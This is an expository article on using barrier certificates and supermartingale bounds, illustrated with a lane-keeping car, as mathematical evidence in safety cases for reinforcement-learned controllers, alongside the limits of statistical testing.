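# Barrier certificates and supermartingale proofs as evidence in safety cases for learned controllers

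## Learned controllers and what a safety case must show

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a machine. It is chosen so that the way the number changes from one step to the next puts an upper limit on the probability that the machine ever reaches a dangerous state. When chance affects how the machine moves, the proof relies on supermartingales, random processes that do not rise on average. Researchers now build such proofs for learned controllers, and a developer could offer one as evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

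A controller, such as a thermostat, reads the condition of a machine and chooses its next action. In a learned controller, also called a policy, a neural network usually chooses the action. Training sets the network's internal numbers, most often through reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, typically in simulation, a reward function scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the average total score.

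### The closed loop

Take a car that keeps itself in its lane on a motorway, correcting its steering ten times a second. One equation describes it:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, which consists of the car's sideways offset from the lane's centre, its heading and its speed. These are all the model needs to track about the car to work out what comes next. The policy π turns the state into a steering action. The disturbance w(t) is a random draw that represents gusts, ruts and whatever else the model does not track. The dynamics function f computes the next state from the current state, the action and the disturbance. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses an equation of this form and draws the disturbance at every step from a specified probability distribution. The policy,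 dynamics and distribution together make up the closed-loop system. Because the disturbances are random, the same starting state can lead to many different drives, so we can ask what share of them go wrong.

To state the safety question precisely, an engineer has to define an initial set, an unsafe set and a horizon. The initial set contains the states in which a drive may begin, say within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre and pointing nearly straight ahead. The unsafe set contains the states the car must never enter. For a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide, these are the states with an offset above 0.85 metres, where a wheel crosses the line. The horizon is the number of steps over which the guarantee should hold, and it can be infinite. A one-hour drive has 36,000 steps, so a limit of one lane departure in a million drives allows an average departure probability of less than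 three in a hundred billion per step.

Mature tools can check a network by itself, state by state, for bad actions, but passing such checks does not establish that the controller is safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy helps to determine which states it will meet next, so small errors can accumulate into a violation even when every decision passes its check. At 108 km/h, for example, a heading error of a tenth of a degree carries the car about a metre sideways in twenty seconds if nothing corrects it, though no single steering command along the way need look wrong. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) likewise concludes that a safety argument has to cover the controller and its environment together, over time.

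### What training on average reward leaves open

Most reinforcement learning algorithms optimise only expected performance, as Žikelić and colleagues note. Suppose the lane-keeping car loses one point for every minute of travel and 1,000 points for leaving its lane. A more aggressive policy that saves a minute per trip but adds one lane departure in every 10,000 trips gains one point per trip and loses an average of 0.1, so training will favour it. A designer could raise the penalty, but the algorithm learns from its training trips, and 500 trips with that policy would contain no extra departure about 95% of the time.

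Some methods add an explicit safety constraint, usually a cap on some expected cost. These help, but a cap on an average can still allow rare, severe outcomes. If the cost is time spent in a hazardous area, a mean of five seconds is compatible with a rare trip that includes ten minutes there. Many policies trained on reward may fail very rarely, but a high average score does not show how often they fail.

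### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It makes a claim about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence is what people have observed or computed, such as test logs, proofs and design records. The argument connects the evidence to the claim in steps small enough for a reviewer to challenge one at a time.

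Safety cases developed as an alternative to fixed lists of required evidence. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) explains that standards and guidelines used to prescribe which evidence a developer must supply, and in some industries still do. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and people independent of the developers must confirm 33 of them. Rushby knew of no aircraft accident or serious incident that investigators had traced to a flaw in software development. Yet committees chose the objectives, partly by revising earlier editions, and nobody has a good account of why they work. Without that rationale, the list gives little help in deciding what evidence a new technology such as a neural network needs. In a safety case, the developer writes the rationale down. Britain's Ministry of Defence simplified its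 software procurement standards along these lines and asked contractors for a case about the particular system they were delivering.

For the lane-keeping car, a very small case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** on dry motorways below 110 km/h, the probability that the car leaves its lane during a one-hour drive is at most one in a million.
  - **Subclaim A:** an offset above 0.85 metres is the right definition of leaving the lane. The evidence is a hazard analysis and a survey of lane widths.
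  - **Subclaim B:** the trained network keeps the probability of such an offset below the limit. The evidence is test drives, mathematical analysis or both.
  - **Subclaim C:** the car on the road matches the car that the engineers examined, and it stays within the stated conditions. The evidence is version records for the network, sensor calibration and a monitor that returns control to the driver in rain.

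The argument is that the top claim follows if A, B and C all hold. Rushby wants the subclaims in a finished case to imply the claim, not merely make it plausible. A defeater is a specific reason why a step might fail. For example, test results may come from an earlier version of the software, or the program that checked a proof may be unsound. A defeater can also expose a gap in the tree itself. The case above has such a gap because no subclaim covers roadworks that shift the lane markings overnight. Rushby recommends that several reviewers with different points of view look for defeaters, because people who write safety cases tend to look for confirming evidence.

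A learned controller causes the most difficulty for subclaim B, and the most directly relevant guidance comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from setting the scope through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment, and supplies a reusable argument pattern for each. At the verification stage, it distinguishes testing from formal verification, which proves mathematically that the model has a stated property. A developer may use either or both but has to justify the choice. *Verification of the learned model*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, makes the same distinction between dynamic testing and static analysis of the learned algorithm.

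Each kind of evidence needs supporting claims. A developer who relies on tests must show that they cover enough operating conditions, that the test data were not used in training, and that the test platform resembles the real one. A developer who relies on proof must show that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement, that the formal model behaves like the learned one, and that the assumptions about the environment hold. Hawkins and colleagues name the claims about the test platform and the formal model but do not develop them, so a developer has no argument pattern to follow for either. They also criticize proofs of the wrong property. A guarantee that an image classifier tolerates a pixel change of 0.06 on one picture is little evidence of how it copes with rain.

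The original guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The modest requirements were to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. In 1,000 trials with random placements, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, collided 7.56% of the time and averaged 15.94 steps in the zones. A separate verification team got similar figures from 500 random trials, then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and average time in the zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle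 missed two of its three requirements.

The targeted tests were worth including, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. With 1,000 trials, a measured 60.2% is consistent with any true rate from roughly 57% to 63%, so it hardly demonstrates "at least 60%". The measured 57.6% is also within sampling error of the 60% target. The 20-step limit appears to apply to every mission, but the team compared it with an average.

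The same team also estimated a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further runs and analysed it formally with a model checker, a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formula. The results looked acceptable, at 60.4% success and 5.8% collisions, but showed no sign of the trouble near the obstacle. The published formulas also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided", so read literally they require a crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results have the two outcomes the right way round, and the error is probably only in print. Still, it shows why York asks for a written justification of every translation from requirement to formula.

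### What clean tests can show

Testing can easily show that a controller meets a 10% collision limit, but showing that it meets a limit of one in a million is much harder. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the probability of at least one failure in n trials, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n if each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability of no failures is therefore (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the failure probability. If the true value were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

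To support a failure rate of one in a million, the car needs about three million one-hour drives without a failure. The 36,000 steps within a drive do not count as separate trials because each depends on the one before. One car driving day and night would take about 340 years. If one drive fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million drives. Good systems can also fail this test. A car whose true failure rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million drives without a failure, and a car ten times safer would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

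Aviation standards are much stricter. US guidance puts the tolerable probability of a catastrophic failure at around one in a billion per flight-hour. Butler and Finelli used a slightly different target, one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the expected wait for a single failure in testing would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

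Testing alone also supports only limited confidence under a Bayesian analysis, which updates an observer's prior belief on the evidence. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this approach to show that an observer who begins in ignorance and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failure. To be much more confident than that, the observer needs grounds other than the test.

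These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Retraining a network after a failure produces a different controller, so earlier drives without failures can't simply be counted as evidence for the new one. Simulation may make three million drives feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, two decades after their original paper, that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each run passed. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, which depends on the system and on what evidence its builders can gather.

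Analysis can provide some of that evidence. Rushby writes the probability that a system survives n independent demands as q + (1 − q)(1 − r)^n, where q is the confidence that the system has no relevant fault and r is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand. As n grows, the second term shrinks but q stays the same, so good grounds for believing that a fault is absent remain useful throughout a fleet's life. This makes proof attractive for rare failures.

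A certificate for a learned controller would bound the probability of failure across the whole closed loop without anyone having to wait for failures to appear. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the product itself may differ. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that costly analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. What would a certificate add to a safety case, and under what conditions?

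## How a barrier function bounds the probability of failure

To build a barrier certificate, an engineer looks for a function B that assigns low numbers to the states where the machine starts and high numbers to the states it must not enter. If B does not increase on average at any step, the machine is unlikely to reach a forbidden state, and Ville's inequality (1939) bounds the probability that it does.

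### Systems without chance

The argument is simplest when nothing is random. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, considered systems that move continuously according to an equation dx/dt = f(x, d), in which d is a disturbance that can take any value within known limits. They call B a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

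- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- At every state where B(x) = 0, the motion does not increase B, whatever value d takes.

On a path from an initial state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero. B changes continuously along the path, so it would have to pass through zero, where the system's motion does not increase it. The system therefore cannot cross the states where B(x) = 0, which separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. With a barrier certificate, the engineer only has to check inequalities, whereas most earlier methods required estimating the whole set of states that a system could reach.

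Requiring only that B not increase where it is zero does not guarantee safety. Suppose a point moves to the right at a constant speed of 1, with initial states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1, and let B(x) = x³. B is negative at every initial state and positive at every unsafe one. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B is zero. All three conditions therefore hold, yet a point that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe set two seconds later. Requiring B to be strictly decreasing wherever it is zero rules out this example.

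Prajna and Jadbabaie also offer a stricter alternative: the motion must not increase B anywhere in the state space. This closes the hole too, since 3x² is positive everywhere except at zero, but they wanted it because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it. This lets convex optimisation software search for a certificate efficiently. When the system is polynomial, the software looks for coefficients of B that turn each inequality into a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. A neural network is generally not a polynomial, so the search does not apply directly to a learned controller.

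The worst-case method needs a limit on the disturbance, and Gaussian noise has none. A gust of any size has some probability, so there is always some chance that the car leaves its lane, and the useful question is how large that chance is.

### The conditions for a random system

*Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) introduced a version for random systems, and Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, set the worst-case and random versions side by side. For a loop that moves in steps, like the lane-keeping car, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, use conditions that amount to these four:

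- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(x) ≤ b at every initial state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) at every state x outside the unsafe set.

If all four hold, then from any initial state the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most b.

The expectation E in the last condition is an average over the random disturbance w(t), with the present state held fixed. A bad gust may still raise B, as long as the other possible values of w(t) lower it enough to compensate.

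A random process M(0), M(1), M(2), ... is a supermartingale if the expected value of M(t+1), given everything that has happened up to step t, is at most M(t). If the two are always equal, the process is a martingale. A gambler's fortune is a martingale in a fair game and a supermartingale in a game that favours the house.

Suppose the gambler starts with £10, makes fair £1 bets and stops on reaching £100 or going broke. The expected fortune stays at £10 throughout. If more than 10% of runs reached £100, they would raise the average above £10, because no run ends below zero to offset them. So the probability of reaching £100 is at most 10%. The argument fails without the floor at zero, because a gambler with unlimited credit who keeps making fair £1 bets is certain to reach £100 eventually, possibly after running up enormous debts. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes the same point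 about the general theorem on stopping a supermartingale, which holds for any stopping rule if the process is nonnegative.

### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved the general statement in 1939. If M is a nonnegative supermartingale and L is any positive level, then

P(M ever reaches L) ≤ E[M(0)] / L.

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives the proof in a few lines. Let T be the first step at which M reaches L, and let the frozen process equal M until T and keep the value M(T) from then on. Freezing cannot make the average rise, because the frozen process moves as M does until T and does not move afterwards. So at any step n, its average is at most E[M(0)].

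The frozen value is at least L in the runs that have reached L by step n, and at least zero in all other runs. That average is therefore at least L × P(T ≤ n), and dividing by L gives P(T ≤ n) ≤ E[M(0)] / L. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound still holds as n grows without limit.

Let M(t) be B(x(t)), frozen when the system enters the unsafe set. The one-step condition makes M a supermartingale. It starts at or below b and must reach 1 if the system ever becomes unsafe. Ville's inequality with L = 1 then shows that the probability of the system ever becoming unsafe is at most b.

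Freezing makes the bound cover the whole run. Without it, one could still show that the probability of being at or above level L at any particular step is at most E[M(0)] / L, but bounding the whole run would then require adding up the bounds for each step. If the bound is 1% at each of 100 steps, the sum is 100%, which is uninformative, while Ville's inequality gives a bound of 1% for all the steps together.

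Some versions of the theorem, such as the one in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019), require the conditions to hold within a stated region and freeze the process if it leaves that region. Freezing the process makes the proof work, but a path that leaves the region and later enters the unsafe set does not count as a failure. For a safety case, it is therefore safer to treat everything outside the region as unsafe.

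### One system, several certificates

To see what such a bound looks like in numbers, strip the lane-keeping car down to its sideways offset x, in metres:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t)

The controller halves the offset at every step, and w(t) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The car starts at an offset of 0.1, any offset of 1 or more in either direction is unsafe, and the horizon is 100 steps.

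Try B(x) = x². Squaring the next state gives 0.25x² + xw + w². The average of w is zero and the average of w² is 0.0001, so

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] = 0.25x² + 0.0001.

Away from the centre, this is well below x². At x = 0, however, B is zero and the noise can only raise it, by 0.0001 on average, so x² narrowly fails the one-step condition.

Over a finite horizon, the expected value of the barrier function B can be allowed to rise slightly. If B starts at or below b and its expected value rises by at most c per step over N steps, Santoyo and colleagues bound the probability of failure by b + cN. To derive this from Ville's inequality, let M(t) = B(x(t)) + c(N − t), where the second term is an allowance for the rises still to come. The allowance shrinks by c at each step while B rises by at most c on average, so M is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at or below b + cN. Here b = 0.1²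 = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and N = 100, so the probability of leaving the lane within 100 steps is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 2%.

That would be an alarming figure for a car whose steering error is about a centimetre and whose lane boundary is a metre away. Now try B(x) = exp(1000x²). In 2011, Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, searched for barrier functions of this exponential kind. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a standard integral gives

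E[exp(a(m + w)²)] = exp(am² / (1 − 2aσ²)) / √(1 − 2aσ²), provided that 2aσ² < 1.

With a = 1000, σ = 0.01 and m = 0.5x, the term 1 − 2aσ² is 0.8, and the expected next value of B is 1.118 × exp(312.5x²). At x = 0, B rises from 1 to 1.118 on average. It rises by less at every other offset, and falls once |x| exceeds about 0.013. The largest expected increase per step, c, is therefore about 0.118. The starting value is e^10, or about 22,026, and the allowance for 100 steps adds less than 12. Dividing this total by e^1000, the minimum of B on the unsafe set, bounds the probability of failure at about e^−990, or 10^−430.

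Both proofs are valid for the same car. Their upper limits of 2% and 10^−430 are consistent, because any probability below 10^−430 is also below 2%. In this simple system, x(t) is Gaussian at every step, so we can also estimate the true probability, which is about e^−3,720.

| Function B | Value at the start | Largest expected rise per step | Lowest value on the unsafe set | Bound for 100 steps |
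|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 if unsafe, otherwise 0 | 0 | about e^−1,255 | 1 | about e^−1,250 |
| exp(1000x²) | e^10 | 0.118 | e^1,000 | about e^−990 |
| exp(3700x²) | e^37 | about 580,000 | e^3,700 | about e^−3,663 |

The function that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 everywhere else gives a surprisingly good bound. The bound is the worst-case chance of crossing the boundary in a single step, multiplied by 100. It is small because this controller is strong enough to bring a car at an offset just below 1 back to about 0.5 in one step, so crossing would take noise of more than 50 standard deviations. If the controller removed only 1% of the offset at each step, a car at the edge would have a 16% chance of crossing on the next step, and the same function would give no useful bound. A certificate that rises gradually can still account for how unlikely the car is to reach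 the edge. For the weaker controller, exp(90x²) gives a bound below e^−87.

### Where the looseness comes from

The bound from x² depends only on the mean and variance of the noise, so the 2% figure holds for every noise distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Suppose w is almost always zero, but about once in 12,000 steps it is a jolt of 1.1 metres to one side or the other. The standard deviation is still 0.01, and the car leaves its lane in about 0.8% of 100-step runs, so 2% is reasonably tight for a bound that covers all such distributions. The exponential function gives a far smaller bound because it also uses the shape of the Gaussian tail, where jolts of that size practically never happen.

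In principle, a certificate can give an exact bound. Let V(x) be the true probability of ever reaching the unsafe set from state x. V is never negative, equals 1 on the unsafe set, and everywhere else equals the expected value of V at the next state. It therefore meets all the conditions for a certificate, and the bound it gives is exact. For a finite horizon, the same works if the function also depends on how many steps remain. Computing V would make a certificate unnecessary, so the practical task is to find a function close enough to V to give a useful bound and simple enough to check.

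Ville's inequality also cannot be tightened in general. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements* cites a process for which it holds with equality, built from Brownian motion, the continuous random motion used as the standard model of noise.

Freedman's inequality can give a tighter bound than Ville's when the engineer knows more about how the system varies. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses a safety margin h that is positive at safe states, as is common in control engineering. Because this reverses the sign of B, the requirement that B never fall below zero becomes an upper limit on h. That is awkward when h is something like the distance from an obstacle on open ground. Freedman's inequality needs no upper limit on h, but it does need limits on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step and on its variance. Suppose h is capped at 10, starts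 at 5 and does not shrink on average, no step takes it more than 1 below its expected value, and its standard deviation per step is 0.1. Over 100 steps, the paper's version of Ville's bound allows a 50% chance of failure, while its formula based on Freedman's inequality gives about 0.3%.

As in the car example, much of the gain comes from using an exponential, because Freedman's proof applies the supermartingale argument to an exponential of the process. The limit on single steps rules out Gaussian noise, so an engineer would have to cut off the tails of the noise in the car example first.

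### Continuous time

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas treat systems that move continuously, where there is no "next step" to average over. A standard model is the stochastic differential equation

dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dW,

in which f is the average motion, W is Brownian motion and g sets the strength of the noise. The generator takes the place of the one-step expectation. It gives the rate at which the expected value of B changes from the present state, and for a single state variable it is

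AB(x) = B′(x)f(x) + ½g(x)²B″(x).

The condition that B does not rise on average becomes AB(x) ≤ 0, and the other three conditions do not change. B must have a second derivative, so a function that jumps from 0 to 1 no longer qualifies.

The first term is the rate of change of B along the average motion, as in the certificate without chance. The second comes from the noise. Over a short time dt, Brownian motion typically moves by about √dt, so the square of that movement is about dt, which is large enough to matter. Where B curves upwards, as x² does, a step to one side raises it by more than an equal step to the other side lowers it, so the noise raises the average. An engineer who leaves out the second-derivative term will conclude that x² never rises for a car that steers towards the centre, and will get a bound that is too low.

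The continuous version of the example is dx = −0.693x dt + 0.0136 dW. It halves the offset over each unit of time and, when observed only at whole units, has the same probabilities as the stepwise car. For B = x² the generator is −1.386x² + 0.000185, so the expected value of B rises at a rate of at most 0.000185. Over 100 units of time the bound is 0.01 + 0.0185, or about 2.8%. This is higher than the stepwise bound partly because it also covers the time between steps. The stepwise bound covers only the sampled times, as Cosner and colleagues note of their own results, so a car could in principle cross the line and return between two samples without being counted as a failure.

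### When there is no time limit

A certificate that meets the four conditions bounds the probability of failure for all time, not just for 100 steps. No certificate can give such a bound when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded.

At any safe offset, the stepwise car has some chance of leaving its lane on the next step. That chance is smallest at the exact centre, where the noise has to exceed 100 standard deviations to take the car out. This minimum chance, p, is about e^−5,005, which is above zero. Since the car faces a chance of at least p at every step, the probability of staying safe for n steps is at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So the car eventually leaves its lane with probability 1. Widening the lane makes p smaller, but the same conclusion holds for any finite width.

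So no function can satisfy all four conditions with b below 1, since it would prove something false. Cao and colleagues make this point for any system that adds Gaussian noise to a function of the present state and has a bounded safe set. Better control does not help. Cosner and colleagues give the example of a system whose next state is the control action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and whose safe states lie between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always zero, the system has at least a 30% chance of failing at every step.

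The result has no practical importance for the car, because the typical wait is around e^3,750 steps. At ten steps a second, the universe is only about e^43 steps old. But the result does explain why so many papers fix a time horizon. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) relaxes its safety requirement to a finite number of steps when the noise is unbounded. For the same reason, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) considers the probability of leaving the safe region within a finite time.

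A theorem published in 2021 stated that a system under Brownian noise stays safe for all time with probability 1 if its safety margin h shrinks, on average, no faster than at a rate equal to h. Without noise, this condition is enough, because a margin that loses a fixed share of itself per second never reaches zero. Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem with a counterexample in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Let x be Brownian motion starting from zero, let the safe states be x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, so the condition holds wherever h is positive. The theorem then implies that x never goes negative, but at any given later moment x is negative with probability one half.

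The faulty proof used induction over the successive times at which the margin crosses a chosen level, and assumed that these times eventually cover the whole future. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction never gets past that moment. So and colleagues cite five later papers that used the guarantee.

A related result does hold for barrier functions that grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set. These functions guarantee safety with probability 1, but only if the controller pushes back hard enough near the edge. As the margin h shrinks to zero, the push towards safety, relative to the variance of the noise, has to grow at least about as fast as 1/h. A push that grows without limit but more slowly, such as 1/√h under constant noise, still leaves some chance of escape. Real motors and brakes have a maximum force,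 so they cannot meet this condition under noise that does not fade near the boundary.

Suppose instead that the car's noise never exceeds 0.4 in either direction. If |x| is at most 0.8, the next offset is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8, so a car that starts at 0.1 stays within 0.8 forever. The function B that is 0 when |x| ≤ 0.8 and 1 otherwise meets all four conditions with b = 0, for an unlimited horizon.

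Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 exceeds 0.4 about once in e^804 steps. No test programme could distinguish it from the same noise with its tails cut off at 0.4. Yet the car will certainly leave its lane some day under the Gaussian model and never will under the truncated one. A guarantee for all time can therefore depend entirely on an assumption about the noise that nobody could check by measurement. The 100-step bounds for the car are much less sensitive to this assumption, since cutting off such thin tails barely changes them.

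### What the bound covers

The theorem applies to every initial state separately, so one bad starting state can raise b. If the car may start anywhere within 0.2 of the centre, the x² certificate has b = 0.04, and the bound for 100 steps is 5% instead of 2%. Santoyo and colleagues note that an engineer who knows the exact starting state x(0) can replace b with B(x(0)). Random trials usually give an average over starting positions, which can hide a bad one, as it did for the simulated delivery vehicle that started close to its obstacle.

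For each starting state, the probability is over the random disturbances, which follow the distribution the engineer specified. The proof also needs the one-step condition to hold given everything that has happened so far. It does in the car model, because each w(t) is independent of the earlier ones. But real gusts last longer than a tenth of a second, and a steady push of w at every step would move the car to an offset of 2w, because the controller removes only half of the offset each time. To handle such gusts properly, the engineer has to make the wind part of the state and find a certificate for the larger system.

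The bound is conditional on that noise model, and a tight certificate may tolerate less error in it than a loose one. If the standard deviation is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the x² bound rises from 2% to 5%, while exp(1000x²) needs a smaller coefficient to certify anything.

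## Conditions for finite time, reaching a goal and temporal logic

The four conditions for a random system concern how likely the system is ever to become unsafe. An engineer may instead need to know whether a car stays in its lane for an hour, whether a robot reaches its charging point, or whether a controller keeps responding to the alarms it receives. Researchers have developed a certificate for each of these, using functions of the state and one-step conditions on the functions' expected values. The certificates differ in how much an expected value may rise, how much it must fall, and at which states.

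### A fixed number of steps

Steinhardt and Tedrake introduced the c-martingale, a certificate B whose expected value may rise by up to c per step. It gives the finite-horizon bound b + cN, which grows linearly with the number of steps N and so becomes useless over long horizons. For the car that halves its offset at every step, B(x) = x² gave b = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, so the bound reaches 100% after 9,900 steps, or sixteen and a half minutes.

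The c-martingale condition ignores how strongly the controller pulls the car back. Harold Kushner had studied a condition that includes this pull in work on stochastic stability in the 1960s, the period of the book *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967). Santoyo and colleagues turned it into a barrier certificate:

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1.

Here 1/α is the share of B that survives a step, and β is what the noise can add. Setting α = 1 gives the c-martingale condition. If β ≤ 1 − 1/α, so that the pull is strong enough for the noise, then

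P(failure within N steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)(1 − β)^N.

The proof uses M(t) = 1 − (1 − B(x(t)))(1 − β)^(N−t), which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever B is. Kushner's condition implies that M does not rise on average if β ≤ 1 − 1/α. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of failure by the initial value of M, which is at most the expression above. In effect, each step removes at most a fraction β of the remaining probability of being safe, whereas the c-martingale bound subtracts a fixed amount at each step.

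For the car, α = 4 and β = 0.0001. Over 100 steps, Kushner's bound is 1.99%, hardly better than 2%. After 9,900 steps it is 63%, where the c-martingale bound has just become useless, and after an hour it is 97%. So the sharper formula never exceeds 100%, but it can't rescue a poorly chosen B. When the noise is too strong for the condition on β, Kushner's bound becomes

bα^(−N) + (1 − α^(−N)) × αβ/(α − 1).

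This is a weighted average of the starting value and a level above 1, so it helps only over short horizons.

Santoyo and colleagues search for B among polynomials. The search is convex only if α is fixed, so they try a range of values for α. They also minimise b + β instead of the bound itself, which keeps the computation simple but may give a looser bound. They report that their polynomials gave tighter bounds in practice than Steinhardt and Tedrake's exponential functions. For the lane-keeping car, however, an exponential gave a bound hundreds of orders of magnitude tighter than x² did.

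### Reaching a goal

Meeting a safety limit doesn't show that a system reaches its goal, since a parked car satisfies any limit on lane departures. To show that a system reaches a target set, an engineer can use a ranking supermartingale, a nonnegative function V whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the system enters the set. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced these functions in 2013 to prove that programs that make random choices eventually halt.

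Every step outside the target lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V cannot fall below zero. If the system starts at x(0), the expected number of steps outside the target is therefore at most V(x(0))/ε. Since this bound is finite, the system reaches the target with probability 1.

The fall at each step has to be at least a fixed amount. If a car's offset halved at every step, without noise, it would keep falling but never reach zero.

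For the car with noise, suppose the target is any offset within 2 centimetres of the centre, and let V(x) = x². The expected fall in V in one step is 0.75x² − 0.0001, which is at least 0.0002 everywhere outside the target. Starting from an offset of 0.1 metres, where V = 0.01, the car needs at most 50 steps on average to reach the target. The true average is about three steps, and the bound is higher because it uses the smallest fall for every step.

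A ranking supermartingale does not limit what happens on the way, and the car could leave its lane before returning to the centre. Žikelić and colleagues combined the two requirements in the reach-avoid supermartingale. Let p be the required probability of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set, with p below 1. A continuous function V is a reach-avoid supermartingale if:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
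- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x that is outside the target and has V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The third condition sets the level that V must reach before the system can become unsafe. This level is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for p = 0.9, 100 for p = 0.99, and a million for a failure probability of one in a million. No finite level is sufficient for p = 1.

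The proof tracks V until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p), whichever happens first. It then sets the process to zero permanently in the first case and freezes it at 1/(1 − p) in the second. Before either event, the process's expected value falls by at least ε per step, so by the ranking argument one of the two events happens with probability 1, after at most V(x(0))/ε steps on average. The published proof omits the division by ε, but this doesn't affect the result because the proof needs only a finite bound. The process starts at or below 1, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. In all other runs, which have probability at least p, the system reaches the target without having been unsafe earlier, because V would have had to reach 1/(1 − p) first.

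V(x) = 100x² is such a certificate for the car. It equals 1 at an offset of 0.1 and 100 at the edge of the lane, and its expected value falls by at least 0.02 per step outside the 2-centimetre target. So the car gets back to the centre without leaving its lane with probability at least 99%. V(x) = (10x)⁶ rises from 1 to a million over the same distance, so it can certify all but one run in a million, but with a larger target. The noise raises this steeper function more near the centre, so its expected value no longer falls at an offset of 2 centimetres, though it does fall everywhere outside a target of 3 centimetres.

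These guarantees have no time limit, but they apply only until the car reaches the target. They can therefore hold even though the noise is Gaussian and the car is certain to leave its lane eventually.

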